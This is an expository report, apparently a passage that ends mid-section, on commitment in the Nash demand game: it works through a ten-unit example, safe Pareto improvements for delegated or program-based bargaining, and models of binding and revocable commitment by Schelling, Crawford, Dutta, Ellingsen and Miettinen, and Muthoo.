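# Commitment in the Nash demand game: can a bargaining outcome be improved for everyone, whatever the players demand?

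## The Nash demand game and what a safe commitment would have to do

The Nash demand game is a simple model of bargaining in which two players divide something of fixed size, such as a sum of money or a piece of territory. Both players name the share they want at the same time. If the two shares fit within the total, each player gets what they asked for. If the shares add up to more than the total, the demands are incompatible and both players get a breakdown payoff, which is zero in the plain version of the game and negative in versions where failure means a damaging conflict. The game has only one round.

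Players of this game can end up with nothing even though many divisions would have been better for both. Economists, and more recently computer scientists, have therefore studied what the players could do beforehand, such as committing to a demand, committing to a rule for handling incompatible demands, or sending someone else to bargain under fixed instructions. The difficult question is whether any such commitment can leave nobody worse off than they would have been without it, whatever the players demand.

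In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the mathematician John Nash (1950) described two ways to solve bargaining problems. One starts from axioms that a solution should satisfy. The other models the negotiation itself as a game in which the players act separately. His demand game takes the second approach. Nash (1953), an *Econometrica* article with the same title as the RAND paper, gave the game its lasting form. In that article, the players first choose threats, which determine their payoffs if bargaining breaks down, and then name their demands. Most later work takes the breakdown payoffs as given and studies only the demands.

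### Why the game has so many equilibria

Duman and Trockel (2020) state the rules in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*. Let S be the set of payoff pairs that the players can jointly reach. Player 1 demands x and player 2 demands y. If (x, y) lies in S, they receive x and y. Otherwise, each receives the breakdown payoff of 0. With 10 units to divide, S contains every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 10 or less.

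A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Demands of 3 and 7 are an example. If player 1 asks for 3.5 instead, the demands add up to more than 10 and player 1 gets nothing. If player 1 asks for 2.5, player 1 gets only 2.5. Player 2 can't gain by changing the demand of 7 either, for the same reasons. The same argument applies to any two demands that add up to 10, so every exact division is an equilibrium, however unequal.

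An even split is an equilibrium, but so is a much worse outcome in which both players demand all 10 units and get nothing. If one player lowers their demand to 8, or even to 1, the two demands still add up to more than 10, so both players still get nothing. Lowering it to 0 makes the demands compatible, but that player still gets nothing. Neither player can therefore gain by changing only their own demand.

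Nash knew this and proposed choosing among the equilibria by "smoothing" the game. Suppose the players are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, and let h(x, y) be the probability that their demands fit, which equals 1 within S and falls quickly but continuously towards 0 outside it. Player 1's expected payoff is then x·h(x, y), and player 2's is y·h(x, y). The pair of demands that maximises the product x·y·h(x, y) is an equilibrium of this smoothed game. With y held fixed, y is only a constant factor, so the x that maximises the product also maximises player 1's expected payoff, and the same reasoning applies to player 2. As the uncertainty shrinks, the pair moves towards the point of S where x·y is largest. With 10 units this is (5, 5), whose product is 25, compared with 24 for (4, 6). Where the breakdown payoffs are not zero, the product to maximise is that of the players' gains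 over those payoffs. Economists call the result the Nash bargaining solution.

A greedier demand risks the player's whole share for a small gain. A player demanding 6 units loses more from a given rise in that risk than one demanding 4, and so has more reason to demand less. Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020) presents a related model in which extra toughness always brings some risk of breakdown, and the only equilibrium is an equal split.

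Duman and Trockel credit the game theorist Eric van Damme with turning Nash's sketch of the smoothing argument into theorems in 1987. Within van Damme's class of smoothings, the Nash solution is the only equilibrium that always has an equilibrium of the smoothed game close by. But they also recall an old objection from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who accepted the mathematics but wrote of its use here that "we fail to see why it is relevant". Duman and Trockel add their own objection. If the two players' payoffs taper off at different rates outside S, with a number α between 0 and 1 setting the difference, the smoothed game selects the division that maximises x^α · y^(1−α). When applied here to 10 units, this rule gives (4, 6) for α = 0.4 and (6, 4) for α = 0.6. A suitable α can select any exact division that gives both players something.

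Equal tapering (α = 1/2) seems to be the natural case if the players agree on how large the risk of breakdown is, because breakdown is a single event and both run the same risk of it. If they estimate the risk differently, the equal split is no longer the natural choice. In either case, smoothing picks out a division that like-minded players might settle on, but it does not help two players who hold different views and have already made incompatible demands.

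### The ten-unit game

A small version of the game lets us compare schemes by direct counting. Each player may demand 4, 5 or 6 of 10 units, and each receives 0 if bargaining breaks down. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 demands 4 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
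| **Player 1 demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three cells are equilibria in which each player picks a single demand: (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4). The best reply to 6 is 4, the only demand that yields anything. The best reply to 5 is 5, since 4 yields less and 6 yields nothing. The best reply to 4 is 6. The equilibrium in which both players demand too much and get nothing no longer exists, because nobody can demand more than 6 and a player who demands 4 always gets it.

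Players can also randomise. Suppose player 2 demands 4, 5 and 6 with probabilities p₄, p₅ and p₆. Player 1 will mix all three demands only if each gives the same expected payoff. A demand of 4 always fits and yields 4. A demand of 5 fits unless player 2 demands 6, so it yields 5(p₄ + p₅) on average. A demand of 6 fits only against 4, so it yields 6p₄ on average. The three are equal when 5(p₄ + p₅) = 4 and 6p₄ = 4, which gives p₄ = 2/3, p₅ = 2/15 and p₆ = 1/5. The game is symmetric, so player 1 mixes in the same proportions, and each player expects 4 units.

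Demands are incompatible in this equilibrium when one player asks for 5 and the other for 6, or when both ask for 6. This happens with probability 2 × (2/15) × (1/5) + (1/5)² = 7/75, or a little over 9 per cent.

The players together expect 8 units out of 10, and breakdown accounts for less than half of the missing 2. It destroys 10 units with probability 7/75, an average loss of 14/15 of a unit. The rest is lost because the players demand too little. With probability 4/9 both demand 4, and 2 units go unclaimed. With probability 8/45 one demands 4 and the other 5, and 1 unit goes unclaimed. Together these two cases waste an average of 16/15 of a unit. A scheme that only fixes incompatible demands would therefore leave more than half of this equilibrium's waste in place.

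Whether unclaimed units go to waste depends on the rules. Connell and Rasmusen, in *Splitting a Pie*, find such waste a strange result for a successful negotiation, and they write that Nash divided the remainder equally between the players. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, and Duman and Trockel instead read the 1953 article as giving players exactly what they demand. The ten-unit game follows this exact-demand rule.

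Connell and Rasmusen also solve the version in which players may name any fraction of the total. In one family of equilibria, each player asks for some lowest share a with probability a/(1 − a) and spreads the remaining probability over larger shares up to 1 − a. The chance that a player asks for p or less is then a/(1 − p). With a = 0.4, this formula gives 2/3, 4/5 and 1 at p = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the running totals of the probabilities just derived. Each player expects exactly a. Since a can be any number between 0 and 1/2, some equilibria waste nearly everything. At a = 0.1, each player expects a tenth of the total, and the other four fifths is lost on average.

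A mixed equilibrium needs "balanced" demands, meaning that for each demand one player might make, the other might make the demand that exactly completes the total. Checking the balanced combinations in the ten-unit game gives three more mixed equilibria. In the first, both players demand 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. Each expects 4, and their demands clash with probability 1/9. In the second, player 1 mixes 4 and 5 while player 2 mixes 5 and 6, and they expect 4 and 5 respectively. The third is the same with the players' roles swapped. Even with only three possible demands, the game has seven equilibria, and players who reason perfectly well can still disagree about which one they are in.

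The players need not end up in an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 thinks that player 2 will demand 4 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. Demands of 4 and 5 would then each yield 4 units on average, and a demand of 6 would yield 4.8, so player 1 demands 6. If player 2 holds the same belief about player 1, both demand 6 and get nothing, because each acted sensibly on a wrong belief.

### What the players can commit to

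One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it leaves no player worse off and at least one better off. In the ten-unit game, (5, 5) and (6, 4) are both Pareto improvements on (4, 4). Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, since moving from one to the other in either direction leaves one player a unit worse off. An outcome is efficient if no possible outcome is a Pareto improvement on it.

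Judging a commitment requires comparing it with default play, which is how the players would act if nobody made any new commitment. Default play need not be an equilibrium. In the ten-unit game, it might be (5, 5), incompatible demands of (6, 6), or some mixture, and often nobody knows which.

As Dutta points out, the demand game takes perfect commitment for granted: a player who has named 6 cannot come down to 4 on hearing that the other has also named 6. The commitments at issue here are made earlier. An unconditional commitment binds a player to one demand, whatever the other side does. If only player 1 can make one, and player 2 sees it in time, player 1 commits to 6 and player 2's best reply is 4. For the case where both can commit, Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) observe in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that if one player can commit to hold out for a given share, the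 other can do no better than commit to hold out for the rest. This is true of any share, so the players are as undecided as before. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also doubt, following the economist Thomas Schelling, that bargainers can often make such commitments binding.

A conditional commitment is a binding rule whose action depends on what the other side has committed to. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses payoffs in which each player gets 2 from mutual defection and 3 from mutual cooperation. If both players adopt the instruction "cooperate if the other's instruction is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate, and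 neither gains by switching to another instruction. The gain is easy to recognise because everyone knows what would have happened without the commitments, whereas in the demand game nobody knows this.

Making commitments conditional doesn't prevent clashes by itself either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two people whose AI assistants have to agree on one of three meeting times. The first time gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each, while no meeting gives both 0. Each assistant runs a program that can read the other's. A person might well expect the other to submit a program that demands its owner's favourite time but yields to a program that is certain never to yield. The best response is then to submit a program that never yields. If both people reason this way, they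 both submit such programs and no meeting takes place.

A delegate is a person or program that plays the game for a player under binding instructions. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries each appoint a commission to handle a territorial dispute because they think the commission will judge better than parliament what to demand. The instruction can be as loose as "get us the best deal you can", in which case the player may have no idea what the delegate will demand.

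A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original game might have been played. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term for players who act through delegates. They require that the new instructions be certain to do at least as well for every player as the default ones. DiGiovanni and colleagues extend the term to any change of strategies. Their SPI replaces each pair of programs the players might have used with a pair that is at least as good for both players, and strictly better for at least one of them in at least one case.

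### Three readings of "safe"

A commitment can be safe in at least three senses, and a scheme that is safe in one sense can be unsafe in another.

On the most modest reading, a safe commitment protects a single player against every opposing demand. In the ten-unit game, a demand of 4 does this because the player receives 4 units whatever the other side demands. But against an opponent who demands 4, the player could have had 6. The protection also depends on the cap on demands, since no positive demand is secure if a player may ask for all 10 units. Nor does a guaranteed minimum ensure an improvement. The best demand is 6 against 4, 5 against 5, and 4 against 6, so whichever demand a player would have made by default, committing to a different one does worse against at least one opposing demand.

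An SPI is safe in a wider sense, because it leaves no player worse off, whatever they would have played by default. For example, a rule could leave compatible demands alone and give each player 4 units whenever their demands clash. Six cells of the table would stay as they are, and the other three would go from (0, 0) to (4, 4). Neither player is worse off in any cell, so nobody has to know which cell they would have reached, or put a probability on it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, liken this to dominance in decision theory, where one option is at least as good as another in every possible state of the world.

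However, the comparison holds only if the players make the same demands with the rule as without it, and they may not. Under the rule, a demand of 6 never brings less than 4, so a player who used to ask for 4 out of caution no longer has a reason to. Worse, two players who would have settled on (5, 5) might both demand 6, since they now lose little if their demands conflict, and end at (4, 4). SPI proofs have to address this. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates play games of the same structure in the same way, so that what they would have done in the old game determines what they do in the new one, and "with certainty" means certainty given that assumption.

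On the third reading, a commitment is safe if each player prefers, in advance, to sign it. DiGiovanni and colleagues distinguish this from the SPI property. An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off once the demands are in, but a player deciding whether to join may fear losing bargaining power by doing so. Whether that fear is justified depends on what the player believes about the other side's response, which can't be determined from a table of outcomes. Players can also want to sign a commitment that is not an SPI. If both expect the fully mixed equilibrium, which gives them 4 units each, both will prefer a coin toss between (6, 4) and (4, 6), which is worth 5 to each on average. But if the default would have been (6, 4), player 1 has given up a sure 6 for an even chance of getting only 4.

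Researchers have proposed schemes that address different readings of this question. Players bind themselves to a demand to strengthen their own position. Altered instructions for delegates, and games played with symbols in place of real moves, are meant to protect everyone, whatever the default. In renegotiation, the players name their demands and then, if the outcome is a failure, replace it with a better one. The main results on renegotiation concern what each player would choose beforehand.

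### Why an average gain is not enough

The players might be able to skip all this by estimating what the game is worth to each of them and signing an agreement that gives both a little more. If they expect the fully mixed equilibrium of the ten-unit game, a binding agreement on (5, 5) raises each player's expected payoff from 4 to 5.

That works only if they agree about the default. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If each expects to stay on course while the other swerves, neither will see a fair coin toss as a gain. In the ten-unit game, suppose player 1 expects (6, 4) and player 2 expects (4, 6). Each will want at least 6 to sign an agreement, but there are only 10 units to divide. Milder optimism has the same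 effect. If each player thinks their own favourite division is three times as likely as the other's, and rules out any other division, each expects 5.5, for a total of 11. An agreement on one fixed division, or on a lottery over divisions, can appeal to both players only if their expectations total at most 10.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a case that looks less symmetrical, in which two countries dispute a sea route opened by melting ice. Each believes it will probably get a payoff close to 5, which a country gets by sending its navy while the other only issues an announcement. No combination of moves gives the two countries more than 7 in total, so no outcome can give both what they expect.

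Apart from any honest disagreement, a player who hopes for a better deal has a reason to claim to expect (6, 4) whether or not they believe it, and the other player knows this. So even if their true expectations add up to less than 10, the players may never find out. An SPI avoids this problem because the players don't need to agree on a forecast. The player who expects (6, 4) and the player who expects (4, 6) can each compare the new outcome with the one they expected, and each finds it no worse.

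The same goes for an outsider who has to choose on the players' behalf. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine somebody deciding whether two friends should play Chicken or receive 5 dollars each. The right choice depends on which equilibrium of Chicken, if any, the friends would reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard the general problem of predicting this as unsolved and probably unsolvable.

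This may be too pessimistic, since one might expect symmetric play in a symmetric game. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this objection in the 2021 paper, where the territorial dispute has exactly one symmetric equilibrium. The ten-unit game has three: (5, 5), the mixture of 4 and 6, and the mixture of all three demands. Each player gets 5 in the first and an expected 4 in the other two. Many people would still bet on (5, 5) because an even split is the obvious demand, and in a game this simple they may well be right. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that they chose a symmetric example for simplicity, and that in many games no equilibrium stands out in this way. If one player would lose more from breakdown, or has a better claim to the goods, the players may disagree about what counts as an even split.

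## A binding demand, and a demand that can be withdrawn at a cost

The simplest commitment binds a player, or a delegate acting for the player, to one demand. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, made the classic case for it. When two people negotiate over a price, there is usually a range of deals that both prefer to no deal. Each knows that the other could retreat a little further, so neither can defend a position by argument alone. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because someone who has lost the ability to retreat can hold a position.

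His main example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house. A delegate can serve the same purpose. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 and no more, and the board can't meet again for several months, the seller gains nothing by pressing the agent.

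This works only if the other side knows about the commitment and cannot undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Bets with many people would be harder to cancel, because the seller would have to deal with all of them.

Timing also matters. Schelling imagined a society in which everybody treats the words "cross my heart" as binding. Whoever first attaches them to an offer wins, because the other person can only take it or leave it. But if the two bargain by letter, and each is bound as soon as he signs, both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Someone whom letters can't reach has an advantage if the other side knows it, because no message can deter that person from signing.

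The basic idea has some experimental support. Miettinen (2022), in *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, describes a study by Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. When one side could send a delegate, that side earned more. The delegates had a financial reason to refuse less than half, and the proposers adjusted their offers. In theory this should work only if the other side can see the delegate's contract, but in the experiment delegation made the shares more equal even when the contract was hidden.

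### One bound demand in the ten-unit game

If player 1 visibly binds a delegate to demand 6, player 2 will ask for 4. If both players would otherwise have demanded 6 and got nothing, both gain from the commitment. But if they would have settled on (5, 5), player 2 loses a unit. And if player 2 doesn't learn of the commitment and demands 5, both get nothing.

Binding the delegate to 5 has the same defect. Player 1 loses a unit if the default was (6, 4), and player 2 loses one if it was (4, 6). If the delegate is bound to 4, player 2 demands 6, so player 1 does worse than under a default of (5, 5) or (6, 4). The best demand still depends on the opposing one, and none of the three bound demands leaves both players at least as well off under every default.

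If both players bind themselves without seeing what the other has done, they are just playing the demand game earlier, and if one is bound to demand 6 and the other to demand 5 or 6, both get nothing. The advantage Schelling described belongs to a player who commits alone or is seen to commit first, so the players can fight over who that will be.

### When both sides try to bind themselves

Schelling expected stalemates of this kind but offered no formal model. Vincent Crawford supplied one in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). In his model, both players announce demands. If the demands are incompatible, each player either sticks to their own or backs down and accepts what the other's demand leaves. Backing down has a cost, which neither player knows when announcing a demand. Each learns their own cost, but not the other's, before deciding whether to back down.

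Dutta solves a simple version of this model. With probability q, a player's cost of backing down is larger than everything at stake, and otherwise it is zero. A player who draws the high cost never backs down. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains. In the equilibrium Dutta constructs, each player demands a share of (1 + q)/2, and a player with no cost backs down. Bargaining fails only if both draw the high cost, which happens with probability q².

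For 10 units and q = 0.2, the equilibrium demand is 6, so the result carries over to the ten-unit game. In 64 per cent of cases both players can retreat freely, and they get 5 each. In another 32 per cent one player is stuck and gets 6, while the other gets 4. In the remaining 4 per cent both are stuck and get nothing. Each player expects 4.8 units, a little less than the 5 each would get if both demanded 5.

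The players don't both demand 5, because each would then be tempted to demand 6, knowing that they could usually withdraw the demand. Against an opponent who demands 5, a player who demands 6 can retreat freely with probability 0.8. Retreating brings 5.5 if the opponent also backs down and 5 if not, or 5.4 on average. With probability 0.2 the player can't retreat freely and stays at 6, which they get four times out of five. On average, demanding 6 therefore brings 5.28 units.

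Dutta proves that an equilibrium with a breakdown probability of q² exists for every q between 0 and 1, and that every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown when q is below 1/2. Efficient equilibria are therefore possible only when commitments are likely to stick. If both players are almost certain to be stuck with their demands, each has good reason not to make a greedy one.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a starker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, a player either stays flexible or pays a small cost, c, to try to commit to some share. Two flexible players divide the total in a way they both know beforehand, say equally. A flexible player who meets a committed one accepts what is left. If the players' commitments are incompatible, both get nothing. Unlike in the ten-unit game, a player may demand the whole amount.

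Ellingsen and Miettinen do not assume that the players reach an equilibrium. They repeatedly rule out strategies that are strictly dominated, meaning that some other remaining strategy does better whatever the opponent does. Pei (2025) restates the steps in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. For example, if there are 10 units to divide and two flexible players would split them equally, committing to 5 or less is pointless, because a flexible player does at least as well and saves the cost. So each player can assume that the other will either stay flexible or commit to more than 5.

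A player does better to commit to all 10 with probability 0.7, and stay flexible otherwise, than to commit to 7. Against a flexible opponent, this gamble brings 8.5 units on average before costs, compared with 7. Against an opponent committed to more than 5, a commitment to 7 fails and wastes the cost. The gamble wastes it less often, and when the player stays flexible, they can take whatever the opponent leaves. The same reasoning eliminates every commitment between 5 and 10, so the only sensible choices are to stay flexible or to demand everything.

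If commitments never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one player takes all 10 units and the other stays flexible. In the third, both players randomise and bargaining usually breaks down. In this report's own calculation for the 10-unit case with c = 0.1, each player commits with probability 0.98, so bargaining breaks down about 96 per cent of the time.

If each attempt succeeds only with probability q, and the cost is low enough, the only remaining outcome is that both players attempt to commit to taking everything. Bargaining breaks down if both succeed, which happens with probability q². Suppose q = 0.6 and c = 0.1. Against an opponent who makes the attempt, a player who stays flexible gets 5 units if it fails and nothing if it succeeds, for an average of 2. A player who also makes an attempt gets 10 when only their own succeeds (24 per cent of the time) and 5 when both fail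 (16 per cent), for an average of 3.1 after the cost. Against a flexible opponent, an attempt is worth 7.9, compared with 5 for staying flexible. Both players therefore make the attempt, and bargaining breaks down 36 per cent of the time. Each expects 3.1 units, though both would have got 5 if neither had tried to commit. A more reliable commitment device leaves both worse off because breakdown is more likely, with a chance of 81 per cent at q = 0.9.

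This conclusion depends on players being free to demand everything. If an opponent demands everything, a player has nothing to lose by trying the same. If nobody may demand more than 6, as in the ten-unit game, a flexible player is sure of at least 4. With q = 0.6, staying flexible against an opponent who attempts 6 is then worth 4.4 units, while attempting 6 in return is worth only 3.1. A player therefore does better by staying flexible against such an opponent, though each would still like to be the only one to attempt 6. With this cap and a negligible cost, attempting 6 is the better choice whatever the opponent does only if q is below 0.2.

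### What decides whether a commitment succeeds

The outcome also depends on what the players can see. Miettinen reports that Duozhe Li and, later, Bobby Chung and Daniel Wood let one player observe the other's attempt before deciding whether to make their own. The first player then asks for less, leaving the second enough that they would rather not risk an attempt. With 10 units, q = 0.6 and c = 0.1, and an even split if both end up flexible, the first player can attempt about 6.9 before the second prefers to make an attempt too. The second player needs to see the attempt and its exact size, but not whether it succeeded. If they see the size even slightly imprecisely, Miettinen expects the inefficient result to return.

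Another objection is that the probability of success is fixed. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a commitment to 10 units holds as often as a commitment to 6. Dutta thinks success should depend on the demands, because an opponent left with a decent share finds it easier to give in. One of Dutta's examples is the dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When the two sides announced incompatible demands, neither knew which way public opinion would go. Huge public support then made it very costly for Hazare to retreat. Everyone could see this from the news and the rallies, and the government backed down.

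Dutta models such cases by letting the cost of retreat take any value in a range and letting both players learn the costs almost exactly before they decide whether to stick. If both face the same cost, breakdown can't happen in equilibrium. When demands clash and one is sufficiently larger than the other, either both players stick or the greedier one gives way, so each would prefer to have made the smaller demand. This result requires a little noise in what the players learn, and Dutta gives an example without noise in which breakdown does occur. Simultaneous attempts at commitment can destroy the entire surplus in all of these models, but the models differ in how common this should be.

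Evidence from real disputes doesn't settle the matter. In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, the players can go on bargaining once their commitments wear off, so a clash causes delay instead of a total loss. The model predicts that a dispute that has lasted for months is about as likely to end next week as a new one. Miettinen notes that in 1988 Nicholas Kiefer found this pattern in American labour disputes. Models in which private information causes the delay predict that disputes become more likely to end as time passes, and Paul Fenn and Neil Rickman found this for British health insurance claims.

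Repeated dealings may make people more moderate. In Pei's model, two players bargain in every period, and the last division they reached applies whenever both stay flexible. Pei shows that, if the players are patient and the cost of committing is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to half in almost every period, even though a large demand can set a valuable precedent. They occasionally stay flexible or demand everything, and the risk of facing a demand for everything keeps each from relying on the other's restraint. Pei does not show that players must end up in one of these equilibria.

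With more than two players, efficiency also depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Christoph Vanberg find that an inefficient equilibrium always exists if everyone has to agree, whereas every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. A majority can leave out whoever has made the most aggressive commitment. Two players dividing a sum cannot do this, since each needs the other's consent.

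### Demands that players can take back

Outcomes are much better if players know from the start what it will cost to back down. Muthoo (1992), in *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining*, used such commitments to combine Nash's demand game and Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game in one model. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, studied a one-shot game in which each player names a share and may later accept less at a cost. The Nash bargaining solution, applied to payoffs that include these costs, determines the division. Under certain assumptions about the costs, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which a player's share rises with that player's own marginal cost of backing down.

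Dutta replaces the bargaining formula with a second round, in which each player sticks to their demand or accepts the other's offer. In the simplest case, player 1 loses k₁ for each unit conceded and player 2 loses k₂. Incompatible demands can't be part of an equilibrium in which the players don't randomise. If player 1 gives in after a clash, player 1 receives what player 2 left, minus the loss from conceding, and would have done better to ask for that share at the outset. If neither gives in, both get nothing, and one of them would have done better by asking for what the other left. Demands that add up to less than the total can't be part of such an equilibrium either, since each player could gain by also asking for the remainder.

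The demands must therefore use up the total exactly, but not every division will do. Suppose k₁ = k₂ = 1 and the players are about to divide 10 units as (9, 1). Player 2 can ask for 3 instead, so that the demands exceed the total by 2. Because player 1 has asked for 9, player 2 would get only 1 unit by giving in, at a cost of 2, and so will certainly stick to the demand. Player 1 can give in, take 7 and keep 5 after the cost of 2, which is better than getting nothing.

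Dutta shows that a division into shares z₁ and z₂ is an equilibrium exactly when z₂/z₁ lies between k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁. If both costs equal 1, this ratio can range from 1/2 to 2, so each player can get anything from 3⅓ to 6⅔ of 10 units.

If player 1's cost rises to 3 per unit, player 1 must get between 6 and 8 units. An even split no longer works, because player 1 can ask for 7. Giving in would then bring player 1 five units at a cost of 6, so player 1 won't give in. Player 2, whose cost is still only 1 per unit, gives in because that leaves 1 unit after costs rather than nothing. Player 1 never incurs the higher cost in equilibrium, but it helps player 1 because player 2 knows that player 1 would incur it by giving in. This makes Schelling's point precise. It also shows that player 2 loses, since player 2 can now get at most 4 units and any default that would have given player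 2 more is out of reach.

As both costs grow large in a fixed ratio, the range shrinks to a single division in which the shares are in the same ratio as the costs. Equal costs lead to (5, 5), and costs in the ratio 3 to 2 lead to (6, 4). At that limit backing down is too costly for either player, so the game becomes the Nash demand game, and the argument is another way of choosing among its many equilibria. As with Nash's smoothing, the choice depends on how the analyst perturbs the game, in this case on the ratio of the costs.

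In Dutta's (2023) *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players who both stick to their demands can make new ones in the next period. A player then benefits from patience as well as from a high cost of backing down. Suppose the two players' costs are equal and very large, and a unit received one period later is worth 0.9 of a unit now to player 1 but only 0.8 to player 2. Player 1 then gets two thirds of the total. This prediction is for familiar bargainers, who never follow an inefficient path when they could switch to one that both prefer. Less familiar bargainers may make incompatible demands for several periods before they agree. The delay is limited because a player facing a long enough wait would rather concede.

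In some models, players do incur these costs. Miettinen describes one by Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar in which players announce their positions and then negotiate by alternating offers. They agree at once, but in some cases their announced positions are incompatible, and they incur the cost of backing down.

More importantly for safety, the efficiency results assume that the players have settled on an equilibrium. If they haven't, both may demand 6 in the ten-unit game. Suppose retreating costs each player 1 per unit (k₁ = k₂ = 1). A player who gives in alone takes 4, pays 2 and keeps 2, while the other gets 6. If both hold out, they get nothing. Each wants the other to yield, so the problem is much the same as before. If retreating costs more than 2 per unit, giving in alone is worse than getting nothing, so both players hold out. Allowing retreat can prevent some clashes from ending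 with nothing for either player, but each player has a reason to raise their own cost of retreat, and if both raise it far enough, neither will give in.

### Ruling out some demands in stages

A player can commit by ruling out some demands instead of choosing a single one in advance, just as an army that burns a bridge rules out retreat but can still fight in many ways. Ludovic Renou and, separately, Sophie Bade and colleagues studied games in which players first rule out some of their own actions and then play with the rest. Both studies, published in 2009, found that the pure-strategy equilibria of the original game remain possible and that new outcomes may become possible too. This is a problem for the demand game, which already has too many equilibria.

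Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, get more definite predictions from a different procedure. In each period a player may strike out actions at a small cost, promise to strike out no more, or wait. The process ends when no player who can still commit does so, and the players then choose from the actions they have left. In pure coordination games, where the players rank all outcomes in the same way, only the outcome both like best survives, and they reach it without striking out anything. A player who could have forced that outcome at a small cost, and didn't, must have expected to reach it anyway.

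In the demand game, by contrast, the exact divisions are all efficient, and the players rank them in opposite ways. The ten-unit game also contains ties, since a player gets 0 in several cells, whereas Dutta and Ishii's general existence theorem assumes that no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. Their theorems therefore don't identify a division here, although the game is small enough that we can see what striking out demands would do.

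Suppose player 1 tries to bargain harder by ruling out 4 and keeping 5 and 6. This removes the equilibrium (4, 6), the worst of the three for player 1, and leaves (5, 5) and (6, 4). If player 2 does the same, both players can demand only 5 or 6, and (5, 5) is still an equilibrium. But (6, 6), where bargaining breaks down, is now an equilibrium too, because a player who faces a demand of 6 can no longer ask for 4 and gets nothing with either remaining demand.

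Removing the demand of 6 has the opposite effect. If both players rule it out, their demands are always compatible, and each does best to demand 5. But player 1 would lose a unit by agreeing to this if the default was (6, 4), and player 2 would lose one if it was (4, 6). If only one player rules out 6, that player takes a further risk, because the other can still demand 6.

The order of moves can matter even when commitments are certain to hold. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, by Miettinen and Andrés Perea, lets players bind themselves at a cost before each round of alternating offers. As Miettinen explains in the survey, the proposer already has some commitment power from moving first and prefers to avoid the cost of more. The responder then commits to demanding everything except the minimum the proposer would accept. The players agree immediately, but the responder has the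 advantage that the first proposer has in Rubinstein's original game.

### Replacing breakdown with an even split

So far the players have tried to control their demands. They could instead agree to change what happens when their demands are incompatible. In the ten-unit game, suppose they sign a public agreement that gives each of them 5 units in that case. Compatible demands have the same result as before.

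| | Player 2 demands 4 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| **Player 1 demands 6** | 6, 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

No cell is worse for either player than in the original table. But the agreement gives the players a reason to change their demands, as does the rule that gives each player 4 units after a clash. The effect of the agreement is easy to work out.

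A demand of 4 always yields 4. A demand of 6 now yields 6 against an opponent who demands 4, and 5 against an opponent who demands 5 or 6. Demanding 6 therefore strictly dominates demanding 4. It also weakly dominates demanding 5, which yields 5 against every demand. A player who understands the new rules won't demand 4, whatever they expect the other player to do. Once neither player demands 4, each gets 5, whether they demand 5 or 6.

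Many pairs of players gain from this. Two who would have made incompatible demands get 5 each instead of nothing, and two who would have played the fully mixed equilibrium get 5 each instead of an expected 4. But if the default was (6, 4) or (4, 6), the demands were already compatible, and the player who would have received 6 loses one unit.

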